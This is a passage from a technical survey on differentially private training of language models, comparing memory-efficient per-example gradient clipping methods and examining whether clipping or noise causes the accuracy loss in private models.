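2. At each layer, compute the per-example gradients for that layer only, record their squared lengths and discard them.
3. Add up each example's squared lengths over all layers and take the square root.
4. Compute the clipping factor of each example, cᵢ = min(1, C/length).
5. Multiply each example's loss by its clipping factor, add up the results and run a second backward pass on this reweighted loss.
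6. Add noise and update the parameters.

The second backward pass differentiates a weighted sum of the losses, with the clipping factors as fixed weights, so it produces the sum of the clipped gradients. The program needs this pass because it can't compute an example's clipping factor until it has measured the gradient norm in every layer, and by then it has discarded the gradients. The update is exactly the same as in DP-SGD. Lee and Kifer reported that their implementation sped up training by factors of 54 to 94 with batches of 128.

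The largest layer now determines how much memory is needed. In GPT-2, this is the embedding table, which stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens and contains nearly a third of the model's parameters. For the batch of 1,024, the table's per-example gradients take up about 157 GB, which is less than a third of the 512 GB the naive method needs but still far more than one GPU holds.

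### Ghost clipping

Li and colleagues removed this remaining memory use with ghost clipping, which finds the length of a layer's gradient without computing the gradient. Suppose a linear layer's weight matrix has p rows and q columns, and one example has T tokens. Let a be the T × q matrix whose rows are the layer's input vectors, one per token. Let g, which earlier stood for an example's whole gradient, now be the T × p matrix whose rows are the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The backward pass needs both matrices anyway.

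The example's gradient for the weights is gᵀa, which adds up one p × q matrix per token. Its entry in row r and column s is Σ g_tr a_ts, summed over tokens t. Squaring this entry gives a double sum over pairs of tokens,

Σ g_tr g_ur a_ts a_us, summed over t and u.

Now add up the squares of all the entries. The sum over r involves only the g terms and the sum over s only the a terms, so they separate into two dot products:

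‖gᵀa‖² = Σ (g_t · g_u)(a_t · a_u), summed over t and u.

The dot products between input vectors are the entries of the T × T matrix aaᵀ, and those between output gradients are the entries of ggᵀ. The squared length is therefore

‖gᵀa‖² = vec(aaᵀ) · vec(ggᵀ),

where vec writes out the entries of a matrix as one long vector.

We can check the ghost calculation on two tokens with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0) and output gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weight gradient gᵀa has rows (4, 2) and (3, 0), so its squared length is 16 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 29. The matrix aaᵀ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 9), and ggᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 5 + 3 + 3 + 18, which is also 29. The two 3s come from the interaction between the tokens. A program that added only the squared lengths of each token's gradient would get 23 and clip too little.

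With only one token, the formula gives the gradient's length as the length of a times the length of g. Ian Goodfellow described this case in 2015, and Li and colleagues extended it to sequences. After finding the lengths, ghost clipping runs a second backward pass on the reweighted loss, as fast gradient clipping does, so it also leaves DP-SGD's updates unchanged.

For a text of 100 tokens, the two T × T matrices contain 20,000 numbers, or 80 kilobytes, while the gradient for GPT-2's embedding table contains 38 million numbers. In the running example, the batch still has to be processed in pieces to fit the activations in memory, as it does in ordinary training.

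Ghost clipping adds up squared gradient lengths over layers, which is correct only if no two layers share weights. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* points out that efficient clipping methods typically assume that squared lengths add up across groups of parameters. GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to score the next one. If G₁ and G₂ are the gradients from the two uses, the squared length of their sum is ‖G₁‖² + ‖G₂‖² + 2G₁·G₂. A program that leaves out the last term can underestimate the length by a factor of up to √2, so clipped gradients could still be longer than the clipping threshold C, which would weaken the privacy guarantee. A program can compute the missing term from dot products between tokens too.

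### The 2021 comparison

Li and colleagues searched for the largest batch that ghost clipping and four alternatives could each fit on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, using artificial inputs of 100 tokens. The alternatives were ordinary training, fast gradient clipping, an implementation in Google's JAX library, and Opacus, a library that stores per-example gradients.

Ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus and fitted batches almost as large as ordinary training did. On GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, Opacus and JAX couldn't process even one example at a time. Ghost clipping could, and it processed about 10% more examples per second than fast gradient clipping. On smaller models it was only slightly faster than Opacus, because the second backward pass offset much of the speed gained from larger batches.

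Those versions of the software are now five years old, but the experiment still shows that the memory needed for per-example gradients can't explain why the private models were less accurate. Memory no longer kept Li and colleagues from training GPT-2 with large batches, yet their private models still had a clearly higher perplexity than the non-private ones.

### Saving the second pass

Ghost clipping's extra time comes mainly from its second backward pass. If the forward pass through a linear layer takes one unit of work, the backward pass takes two, one to pass gradients to the layer below and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Ordinary training therefore takes three units. Ghost clipping takes five, plus the work of computing each example's gradient norm, so in theory it takes at least 1.67 times as long.

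Bu and colleagues' book-keeping method brings this back to about three units. During the first backward pass, the program keeps the output gradients g of every layer. After computing the clipping factors, it multiplies each example's g by that example's factor and computes each layer's clipped sum with a single matrix multiplication, so it doesn't need a second backward pass. It also skips computing the ordinary weight gradient in the first pass, since DP-SGD never uses the unclipped sum.

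In exchange, the program has to store the output gradients. GPT-2's linear layers produce roughly 133,000 output values per token, including a score for each possible next token. For 100 tokens, the gradients of these values take about 53 MB per example, a tenth of the size of the per-example gradient. This amount grows with the number of tokens, and at GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 it is slightly larger than the per-example gradient.

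On GPT-2, book-keeping used less than 1% more memory than ordinary training. In theory it takes 1.03 times as long, but it ran at 0.83 times the speed of ordinary training and 1.36 times the speed of the best earlier private method. Bu and colleagues attribute most of the gap between theory and practice to the way PyTorch, the software they used, lets a program intercept the backward pass. The ghost calculation covers only linear, embedding and convolution weights, but these make up 99.9% of the trained parameters in modern networks, so handling the rest separately adds little overhead.

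### Where the saving ends

For a text of T tokens, ghost clipping stores 2T² numbers per layer, while the gradient of a p × q matrix has pq entries regardless of the text's length. Ghost clipping therefore saves memory on a layer only if 2T² is less than pq. The table gives the number of tokens at which the two are equal.

| Weight matrix | Entries in its gradient | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|
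| 768 by 768 | 0.6 million | 543 tokens |
| 3,072 by 768 | 2.4 million | 1,086 tokens |
| 2,048 by 2,048 | 4.2 million | 1,448 tokens |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 16.8 million | 2,896 tokens |

The first two sizes occur in GPT-2, and the last occurs in many models with about 7 billion parameters. One example's gradient for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer takes up 67 MB. Ghost clipping needs 2 MB per example at 512 tokens, 537 MB at 8,192 tokens and 80 GB at 100,000 tokens.

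Ghost clipping loses its speed advantage at an even shorter sequence length. Finding the gradient lengths takes T(p + q)/(pq) times as much work as forming the per-example gradients. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two take equal work at 2,048 tokens.

For each layer, mixed ghost clipping uses either ghost clipping or per-example gradients, whichever needs less memory. Bu, Mao and Xu (2022) developed it for image networks in *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*. In these networks, positions in an image correspond to tokens. Early layers have many positions and few weights, while late layers have few positions and many weights. For ResNet-18 on standard photographs, Bu and colleagues calculate that clipping requires storing 399 million numbers per image with ghost clipping at every layer, 11.5 million with per-example gradients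 at every layer, and 1.0 million with the better choice at each layer. They also added this layer-by-layer choice to book-keeping, and the updates are again the same as those of DP-SGD.

In a language model, the sequence length T is the same in every layer, so mixing the two methods helps less. With long texts, nearly all layers end up using per-example gradients. The memory this takes is still manageable if the program computes these gradients one layer at a time, records their norms and discards them. At 4,096 tokens, the inputs and output gradients of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer take up 134 MB per example, twice as much as the per-example gradient. Long texts therefore do require extra memory, but much less than storing each example's whole gradient would.

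### The cost in a 2026 experiment

Many developers still use far more memory and time than these methods require. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies DP-SGD to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favors the ones people preferred. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, at ε = 16 needed more than 80 GB on each GPU and took six times as long as training without privacy, and the model learned almost nothing about the preferences.

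The paper attributes the memory problem to a conflict between per-example clipping and FSDP, a common technique that splits a model's weights, gradients and Adam averages across several GPUs. Without FSDP, each GPU must hold all of these, which takes 48 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, not counting activations.

This looks more like a limit of common software than of DP-SGD. Bu and colleagues designed their book-keeping code to work with ZeRO, a technique that spreads the same data over several GPUs. Their timings suggest that much of the sixfold slowdown comes from the implementation. Efficient methods have been slow to reach standard tools. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) reports that Opacus's version of ghost clipping was still not ready for production more than two years after Li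 and colleagues published their method.

### Randomized clipping

For long texts, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the gradient's length instead of computing it exactly, using Michael Hutchinson's 1989 method for estimating sums. The program draws a random vector v with p entries, takes its dot product with each token's output gradient, and multiplies aᵀ by the resulting list of T numbers. The squared length of the result equals ‖gᵀa‖² on average.

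In the two-token example, v = (1, 1) gives (7, 2), whose squared length is 53, and v = (1, −1) gives (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. The average of 53 and 5 is 29, the exact answer, but each estimate alone is far off. The program therefore averages over k random vectors, typically 32, with entries drawn from a normal distribution. For each example it stores about kT numbers, a number that grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

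Using the estimate can weaken the privacy guarantee. If the program had used the estimate of 5 above, it would have divided the gradient by √5 instead of √29. With C = 1, the clipped gradient would have had length 2.4. One record could then change the sum by more than C, and noise with standard deviation σC would hide that record less well.

Ullah and colleagues calculate how often such errors occur in the worst case. Low estimates are most likely when the gradient consists of a single pattern, because errors in different patterns partly cancel. With k = 32, the estimated squared length of a single pattern has a standard deviation of 25% of the true value. Their privacy accountant averages the privacy loss over the distribution of these errors and raises σ to compensate. The table gives the result at ε = 2 for the billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 1B, trained to sort BBC news articles by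 topic.

| Random vectors k | Noise multiplier σ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.16 | 88.0 |
| 32 | 1.82 | 95.1 |
| 64 | 1.77 | 95.4 |
| 512 | 1.76 | 95.4 |

With 8 vectors, the program needs almost twice as much noise, but 32 vectors avoid most of that increase. At ε = 0.7 on the same task, 32 vectors raise σ by 7%, from 4.07 to 4.35.

The reported saving of up to 40% is in peak memory for the model's largest layer (8,192 by 2,048), with two texts of 4,096 tokens. Ullah and colleagues measured each layer separately, so the saving for a whole training run could be smaller. For that layer, the method also reduced the arithmetic needed to find the gradients' lengths by 98%.

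Randomized clipping changes DP-SGD's updates through both the estimated lengths and the higher σ, but the effect on accuracy was small. At ε = 2, randomized clipping scored 95.6% on the BBC articles and ordinary DP-SGD scored 94.1%, while both scored about 61.3% on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. On summaries of US bills, randomized clipping scored 0.480 for word overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 0.483 for DP-SGD. The non-private model scored 95.2% on the BBC articles and 61.1% on HotpotQA, so DP-SGD lost about one point on the first task and nothing on the second. Because DP-SGD's noise did so little harm on these two tasks, they are a weak test of how much harm slightly more noise does. At ε = 0.7, where privacy reduced accuracy far more, randomized clipping scored 64.3% on the BBC articles and DP-SGD scored 67.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

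### FlashDP

In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at how data move inside the GPU. A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip. Opacus writes per-example gradients to the main memory and reads them back several times. Ghost clipping and book-keeping avoid this, but they use the same inputs and output gradients twice, once to find each example's gradient length and once to compute the clipped sum.

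FlashDP splits a layer's matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's own memory. For each block, it computes that part of the per-example gradient and its squared length, then adds up the squared lengths across blocks. It then clips the gradient, adds noise and writes only the layer's final gradient to main memory. Blocks can't easily wait for one another on current GPUs, so FlashDP processes examples one at a time and uses the end of each kernel (a small GPU program) as a waiting point.

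FlashDP clips each layer immediately, before all the layers' gradient lengths are available, so it gives each layer its own clipping threshold. Per-layer clipping shortens some layers more than others, which changes the direction of each example's gradient, whereas clipping the whole gradient shortens every layer by the same factor and preserves the direction. Per-layer clipping can also require more noise. If a model has 49 layers and each may contribute a length of C, the whole gradient can reach a length of 7C, and the noise has to be scaled to that length. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found per-layer clipping about as accurate for language models, and they compare FlashDP only with other methods in per-layer mode.

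The table gives their results for GPT-2-large with two sequences of 1,024 tokens on a GPU with 80 GB.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 39.1 | 6,800 |
| Opacus | 47.9 | 3,800 |
| Ghost clipping | 35.3 | 3,800 |
| Book-keeping | 48.1 | 4,500 |
| FlashDP | 39.1 | 5,900 |

With two sequences, even Opacus needed only 23% more memory than ordinary training, because the weights, Adam's averages and the activations took up most of the space. With four, Opacus ran out of memory. Book-keeping also used 23% more than ordinary training with two sequences, but this difference disappeared with four. Bu and colleagues reported a 1% difference with much shorter texts.

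Wang and colleagues also used FlashDP to train Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on four GPUs of the same kind, and reached 90% of the speed of non-private training. A naive implementation would need 52 GB to store the gradient of a single example for this model.

### DP-GRAPE

Exact methods can at best reduce the memory of private training to that of ordinary training, which is already too much for some models and GPUs. DP-GRAPE, a method by Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, goes below that level by changing the algorithm. (Training fewer parameters, as LoRA does, and estimating gradients from forward passes alone also save memory.)

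During the backward pass, DP-GRAPE multiplies each example's gradient for a layer by a random matrix that reduces one of its dimensions to a small number r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and r = 16, the gradient shrinks from 16.8 million entries to about 65,500. DP-GRAPE clips these reduced gradients, adds noise to their average and stores Adam's running averages at the same reduced size. It then uses the random matrix again to convert the result into an update for all the weights. It can recreate each matrix from a stored seed, so it needs to hold only one matrix in memory at a time.

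DP-GRAPE's random projection doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, unlike the random estimates in randomized clipping. The projection doesn't depend on the data, and DP-GRAPE computes the exact length of each projected gradient before clipping it, so no record can contribute more than the clipping threshold C.

A few directions can contain most of the gradient, so GaLore, a non-private method, finds the strongest directions of each layer's gradient instead of choosing directions at random. A private version has to add noise before looking for them, and Mulrooney and colleagues show that this noise makes the singular values so similar that the strongest directions no longer stand out. When they trained an image model from scratch, the private version of GaLore had an average accuracy 4 to 12 points below DP-Adam's, depending on the dataset. DP-GRAPE, which uses random directions, ranged from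 2.5 points below DP-Adam to 1.3 points above it.

For fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with batches of 40, DP-GRAPE used 24.4 GB and DP-Adam used 78.1 GB. This somewhat overstates DP-GRAPE's advantage, because this DP-Adam stored whole per-example gradients, which take up 57 GB for 355 million parameters and 40 examples. Ghost clipping would have saved most of that memory without changing the updates, but it can't shrink Adam's averages. For OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the weights, the summed gradient and the two averages take up about 107 GB in 32-bit numbers. DP-GRAPE fitted this model on one 80 GB GPU, while both DP-Adam and non-private Adam ran out of memory even with one example at a time.

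Despite its altered updates, DP-GRAPE was on average 1.0 point more accurate than DP-Adam on six classification tasks with 512 examples per class. At ε = 2, it was 5.0 points more accurate on SNLI but 3.0 points less accurate on SST-5, a version of the movie-review task with five grades. Accuracy dropped sharply when r was large, and Mulrooney and colleagues recommend values below 16 for fine-tuning. They suspect that the larger total noise from using more directions does more harm.

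Fitting a larger model into memory didn't always improve the results. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, DP-GRAPE at ε = 6 reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 82.0 with the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, but only 79.5 with the 6.7-billion-parameter one. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, the larger model scored higher, with 28.2 compared with 25.5.

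## Does the noise or the clipping do the damage?

A private run clips gradients and adds noise at every step, so its final accuracy doesn't show which of the two lowered it. To separate them, researchers train the same model three times with the same batch size and number of steps: once normally, once with clipping only, and once with the same clipping plus noise. The difference in accuracy between the first two runs is the effect of clipping alone, and the difference between the last two is the effect of adding noise after clipping.

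These gaps always sum to the whole loss of accuracy, but each gap isn't necessarily due to one cause, because its size can depend on whether clipping or noise is applied first. Suppose clipping and noise each halve a model's progress. If clipping comes first, it lowers progress from 100 to 50 and noise then lowers it to 25, so clipping seems to do twice as much damage. If noise came first, the shares would be reversed.

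A fourth run, with noise but no clipping, would expose this problem, but it's hard to set up fairly. The noise has standard deviation σC, and unclipped gradients can be far longer than C. If a typical gradient has length 10 and C is 0.1, removing the clipping makes the signal 100 times stronger relative to the noise, so the noise looks harmless.

Each run also needs its own tuned learning rate, because a poorly chosen one can distort the comparison. With plain SGD, a low clipping threshold shrinks every update, so a clipping-only run may lag because its steps are too short. If the control uses a learning rate chosen to limit the effect of noise, it may train more slowly than it could, and the comparison will then understate the damage from noise.

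### The continuous-time argument

*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the damage to clipping. Its abstract states that noise "only affects the privacy risk but not the convergence". This claim rests on a limit in which the learning rate η approaches zero and the number of steps grows, with their product, the total training time τ, held fixed.

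In one step, noise moves each parameter by a random amount with standard deviation ησC/B. There are τ/η steps, and the variances of independent noise add up, so the total variance per parameter is

(τ/η) · η² · (σC/B)² = τη(σC/B)².

This goes to zero as η does, but the effect of a constant clipping bias does not. Each step contributes η times the bias, so τ/η steps contribute τ times the bias, regardless of η.

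With τ = 100 in the running example, a learning rate η of 1 means 100 steps, and noise displaces each parameter by about 0.0078. At a learning rate of 0.01 there are 10,000 steps, but the displacement is only 0.00078. A constant clipping bias would move the parameters equally far in both runs. Bu and colleagues contrast this with Langevin dynamics, a method that adds noise to explore many plausible models. The noise in each Langevin step shrinks only as √η, so its total effect doesn't vanish as η approaches zero.

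Real training takes finite steps, so the variance above is not zero. To test the argument, Bu and colleagues trained ViT-base on CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and got very similar loss curves at several noise levels. In an earlier version of the paper, Bu, Wang and Long (2021) say that noise will affect convergence when the learning rate is not small. They add that the theory describes the last phase of training, but private training usually stops sooner because the privacy budget runs out.

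A more basic problem is that the limit holds σ fixed, so ε grows without bound as the number of steps increases. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula, in which keeping ε fixed requires σ to grow with the square root of the number of steps. Then σ² is proportional to τ/η, so η cancels out of the variance and the noise does not vanish in the limit. A hundred times as many steps would need about ten times as much noise per step, which undoes the tenfold reduction in the example.

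Clipping could disrupt a large model's training, but the theory gives no reason to expect a permanently higher training loss. Ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps always lowers the training loss, while clipped descent can raise it, as in the example with points at −3, −3 and 9. However, Bu, Wang and Long prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit every example independently, and training settles at all, it settles at zero training loss. In such a model, no example's gradient is a combination of the others, so the clipped gradients can cancel only if they are all zero. The three-point example has a single parameter, so the result doesn't apply to it. The proof covers one threshold for the whole gradient, not separate thresholds for each layer.

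### Loss and accuracy can disagree

Bu, Wang and Long also trained the last block of BERT, about 7 million parameters, on SNLI with C = 0.1. Accuracy rose during training, but the loss didn't fall. After about 51,500 steps they switched to a rule that discards gradients above a maximum length and multiplies the rest by the same factor. Within 2,500 steps the test loss dropped from 1.79 to 1.08, which didn't happen when they continued with ordinary clipping. Clipping therefore accounted for much of the excess loss in this experiment. But the switch left accuracy slightly lower, at 73.1% compared with 74.1%, while non-private training reached 85.4%.

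A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 90% of examples and always reports the same confidence p in its answer. Training can adjust p but not the answers. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p for each right answer, which raises p, and size p for each wrong answer, which lowers it. These balance when 0.9(1 − p) = 0.1p, so p = 0.9, which matches the accuracy.

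Clipping at C = 0.1 limits the gradient from each wrong answer to 0.1, so the balance becomes 0.9(1 − p) = 0.01. The confidence rises to 98.9%. The average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.46, while accuracy stays at 90%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found this kind of overconfidence in RoBERTa-base fine-tuned at ε = 8, as reported in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the differences between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by one number fitted privately on a tenth of the data. All figures are percentages.

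| Task | Accuracy, private | Accuracy, no privacy | Calibration error, private | After temperature scaling | Calibration error, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.8 | 86.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| QNLI | 85.0 | 91.4 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| QQP | 86.9 | 90.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| SST-2 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Raising the threshold on MNLI at the same ε slightly reduced the calibration error but barely changed the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tried the fourth run, noise without clipping, and report higher accuracy and a much lower calibration error. This suggests that clipping does the damage, although removing it also strengthens the signal relative to the noise. They report no clipping-only run in the main text for comparison.

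A language model's perplexity comes from the same logarithmic loss, so overconfidence could explain part of a private model's higher perplexity. If it does, adjusting a single temperature setting would remove some of the gap without further training.

### Clipping with and without noise

Dadsetan and Rudzicz compared private training with clipping alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 using LoRA, with batches of 2,000 examples, 400 steps and ε = 6.7. They tested clipping thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10 as well as automatic clipping, and paired each private run with a run that clipped the same way but added no noise.

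In all four pairs, the private run had the higher validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was widest at step 50 or 100 and narrowed later. With C = 10, the two runs finished with similar losses, so at that setting the noise mainly slowed training.

The private runs were slow to learn, though. At step 100, all four were still at 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. By step 150, three of them had reached 89% to 90%, but the run with C = 10 was still at 50.9%. That run had the highest threshold, so it clipped the least and added the most noise, which makes its slower progress hard to explain by clipping bias.

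Dadsetan and Rudzicz limit their conclusion to the speed of convergence. They write that their results do not establish noise as the main cause of the gap in final performance, and that clipping may also contribute. In further tests with two sizes of RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI, some pairs of model and dataset ended with a substantial gap in loss between the clipping-only and private runs. They report no run without clipping in these comparisons, so the effect of clipping itself remains unknown.

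The distinction between slow training and a worse final model is also less sharp under differential privacy. A non-private developer can let a slow run continue, but a private developer who wants more steps at the same ε has to add more noise to each one. If the privacy budget runs out while the model is still catching up, slow training has in practice produced a worse model.

Noise also did clear damage in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, where only the noise changed. However, the experiment used tiny batches, which made the noise unusually strong.

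### How much one step can gain

*Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* compares training methods by how far a single step can lower the loss. It starts from the second-order expansion, which gives the expected loss after a step, and chooses the best learning rate. As before, ∇L is the true gradient, ḡ the average clipped gradient and H the curvature matrix. Let Σ be the covariance of the clipped per-example gradients. If ∇L·ḡ is positive, the greatest expected improvement is about

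(∇L·ḡ)² / (2 · [ḡᵀHḡ + tr(HΣ)/B + (σC/B)² tr(H)]).

The terms in the square brackets measure the harm from curvature along the clipped gradient, from random differences between batches, and from privacy noise. A run that clips gradients but adds no noise lacks the last term.

Suppose clipping multiplies every gradient by the same factor c, so the average keeps its direction. This multiplies the numerator and the first two terms in the brackets by c² but leaves the noise term unchanged. Without noise, the factors of c² cancel, and clipping does no harm once the learning rate is retuned. In a private run with c = 0.1, the noise term becomes 100 times larger relative to the others. Clipping would therefore look harmless in a clipping-only run, even though it makes the noise much more damaging in the private run.

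When clipping changes the direction of the average gradient, it does harm even without noise. If the curvature is equal in all directions and batch differences are negligible, an angle of 60 degrees between the average clipped gradient ḡ and the true gradient ∇L cuts the best possible improvement to a quarter. Beyond 90 degrees, no positive learning rate lowers the loss to first order. Noise alone always leaves some positive learning rate that lowers the loss on average.

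Zhiqi Bu is the lead author of both this analysis and the continuous-time one, and the two are compatible. The continuous-time analysis describes what happens as the learning rate goes to zero, while this one looks for the learning rate that makes the fastest progress. This one is more relevant when the number of steps is limited, and in that setting noise directly slows progress.

The formula may also explain why the gap on SST-2 narrowed. The noise term shrinks as total curvature, tr(H), falls, and tr(H) fell quickly when Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model. Dadsetan and Rudzicz did not measure curvature, so this explanation is a guess for RoBERTa.

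### The measured length of the bias

Meng and colleagues tracked the length of the clipping bias during private training while testing LM-DP-SGD, which reweights the layers of each clipped gradient to better protect the layers whose outputs reveal most about who was in the training data. They trained four image networks at ε = 5 or 8 and estimated the bias from batches.

The bias shrank steadily during training in all four networks. It was smaller with an ordinary fixed threshold than with AUTO-S or DP-PSAC, although the biases of all the methods were within the same order of magnitude and the methods reached similar accuracy. A variant of LM-DP-SGD that chose the layer weights to minimize the bias had the smallest bias. It also learned faster and finished slightly more accurate than the best of the other methods. This is modest evidence that the bias does some harm, at least in image networks.

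A shorter bias is not necessarily less harmful, however. Meng and colleagues attribute the decline in its absolute length to gradients getting shorter as the model improves, and that length counts harmless shortening of the gradient along with harmful changes of direction. In the three-point example, clipped descent with C = 1 starts at x = 20 and moves toward the minimum at x = 1, but then continues in the wrong direction and stops at x = −2.5.

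| Position x | True gradient | Average clipped gradient | Length of the bias | What clipped descent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 18 | Moves toward the minimum |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Moves away from the minimum |
| −2.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Stops in the wrong place |

The angle between the average clipped gradient and the true gradient would measure the damage from clipping better than the size of the bias does. The bias is largest where it only slows the descent, and smallest where it starts to push the model away from the optimum.

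### Budget, threshold and stage of training

Whether noise or clipping matters more depends first on how long training lasts. Meng and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient over K steps, using a learning rate proportional to 1/√K. Leaving out constants and the effect of sampling, it contains

1/√K + (clipping bias) + dσ²C²/(B²√K).

With σ fixed, increasing the number of steps K shrinks the first and last terms until only the clipping bias remains, much as in the continuous-time argument. With ε fixed, σ² grows in proportion to K, so the last term grows as √K. Longer training then helps at first, but the added noise eventually makes the result worse. Because this is an upper bound, we can't use it to find the best number of steps for a real model, but it shows why we can't assume that only clipping matters in long training at a fixed ε.

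The answer also depends on the clipping threshold, C. Noise is the bigger problem at C = 10, while overconfidence becomes more likely at C = 0.1, so results from one threshold don't necessarily apply to others.

Clipping does the least harm when the examples' gradients agree. Early in training, most gradients may point in roughly the same direction, and clipping mainly shortens them. Later, the remaining gradients increasingly conflict, and clipping can change the direction of their average. Noise is most visible early, when it delays the start of learning, but it still does harm later because the average gradient shrinks and the noise does not. For fine-tuning runs of a few hundred steps, the direct comparisons support noise more strongly than clipping as the cause of slow learning, but they don't establish how much each contributes to the final accuracy gap.

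### The missing language-model experiment

An experiment could measure how much damage clipping and noise each do by fine-tuning a generative language model normally, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. All four runs would use the same large batches and number of steps. A separate non-private run with its own best settings would show how much performance is lost just by adopting private training's settings. The Wikipedia experiment of Ramesh and colleagues could not separate that loss from the loss caused by privacy itself.

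Each run would need its own learning rate, and the whole set would need repeating at several clipping thresholds and training lengths, with σ recalculated each time to keep ε fixed. The noise-only run should keep the private run's ratio of noise to average gradient, so that removing the clipping doesn't also weaken the noise. Continuing the clipping-only run until it stops improving would show whether clipping permanently worsens the model or only slows training. Reporting perplexity before and after temperature scaling would separate overconfidence from worse predictions.

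Running the language-model experiment only once would not be enough. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, retested 11 methods for private training on image tasks. They matched the published results of all 11 in the original settings, but only 7 fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or models. The others had weaknesses such as missing ablations and results from a single run. Because privacy noise makes results vary more than usual, they recommend repeating each experiment and comparing the methods with paired statistical tests. In the language-model experiment, that would mean giving all four runs the same starting weights and batch order, then repeating the set with new random seeds.

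## Do larger models lose more, and can larger batches make up for it?

If noise causes much of the accuracy loss, a larger model should lose more at the same ε, because its noise vector is longer. Published results conflict on whether it does, partly because some experiments compare large private models with small private ones, while others compare each private model with its own non-private version. Suppose a small model scores 80 without privacy and 75 with it, while a large model scores 90 and 82. The large model is the better private model, but privacy lowers its score by 8 points, compared with 5 for the small model. Someone choosing a model needs the first comparison, while the second is the better test of whether extra parameters make noise more harmful.

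### Two sizes of RoBERTa

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million) on four classification tasks, rephrased as filling in a missing word. They report no non-private runs for these tasks, so the non-private figures in the table come from *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* by Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), who copied them from the original RoBERTa paper. All figures are accuracy in percent.

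| Task | Base, ε = 3 | Base, ε = 8 | Base, no privacy | Large, ε = 3 | Large, ε = 8 | Large, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| QQP | 85.6 | 86.1 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| QNLI | 87.4 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 96.4 |

The larger private model is more accurate on every task. It does better at ε = 3 than the smaller one does at ε = 8, so switching to the larger model helped more than relaxing the privacy guarantee.

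It is less clear whether larger models lose more to privacy. At ε = 8, privacy lowers RoBERTa-base's scores by 2.7 to 5.8 points and RoBERTa-large's by 2.6 to 4.7. The large model loses less on all four tasks, though only by 0.1 points on SST-2. But it also makes fewer errors without privacy, so the same percentage increase in errors lowers its score by fewer points. Privacy increases errors by 35% to 72% for the base model and by 32% to 72% for the large one, which is practically the same. The large model's noise vector is about 1.7 times as long at the same σ, B and C, but the extra length has no visible effect on the points lost or the percentage increase in errors.

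To avoid biasing the comparison toward large models, Li and colleagues tuned the training settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the others. RoBERTa-large might therefore have done even better with settings tuned for it. They found the same ordering among four sizes of GPT-2, and larger models also did better on five further tasks.

### GPT-2 up to 1.5 billion parameters

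Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on E2E, the restaurant descriptions, and on DART. DART is a harder set of about 62,000 examples in which the model turns structured data on many topics into sentences. The privacy level was ε = 6.0 for E2E and 6.8 for DART. The ratio in the table is the private model's perplexity on E2E divided by the non-private model's.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, private | Perplexity, no privacy | Ratio | BLEU lost, E2E | BLEU lost, DART |
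|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | 4.02 | 3.19 | 1.26 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 3.87 | 3.06 | 1.26 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 3.79 | 3.01 | 1.26 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

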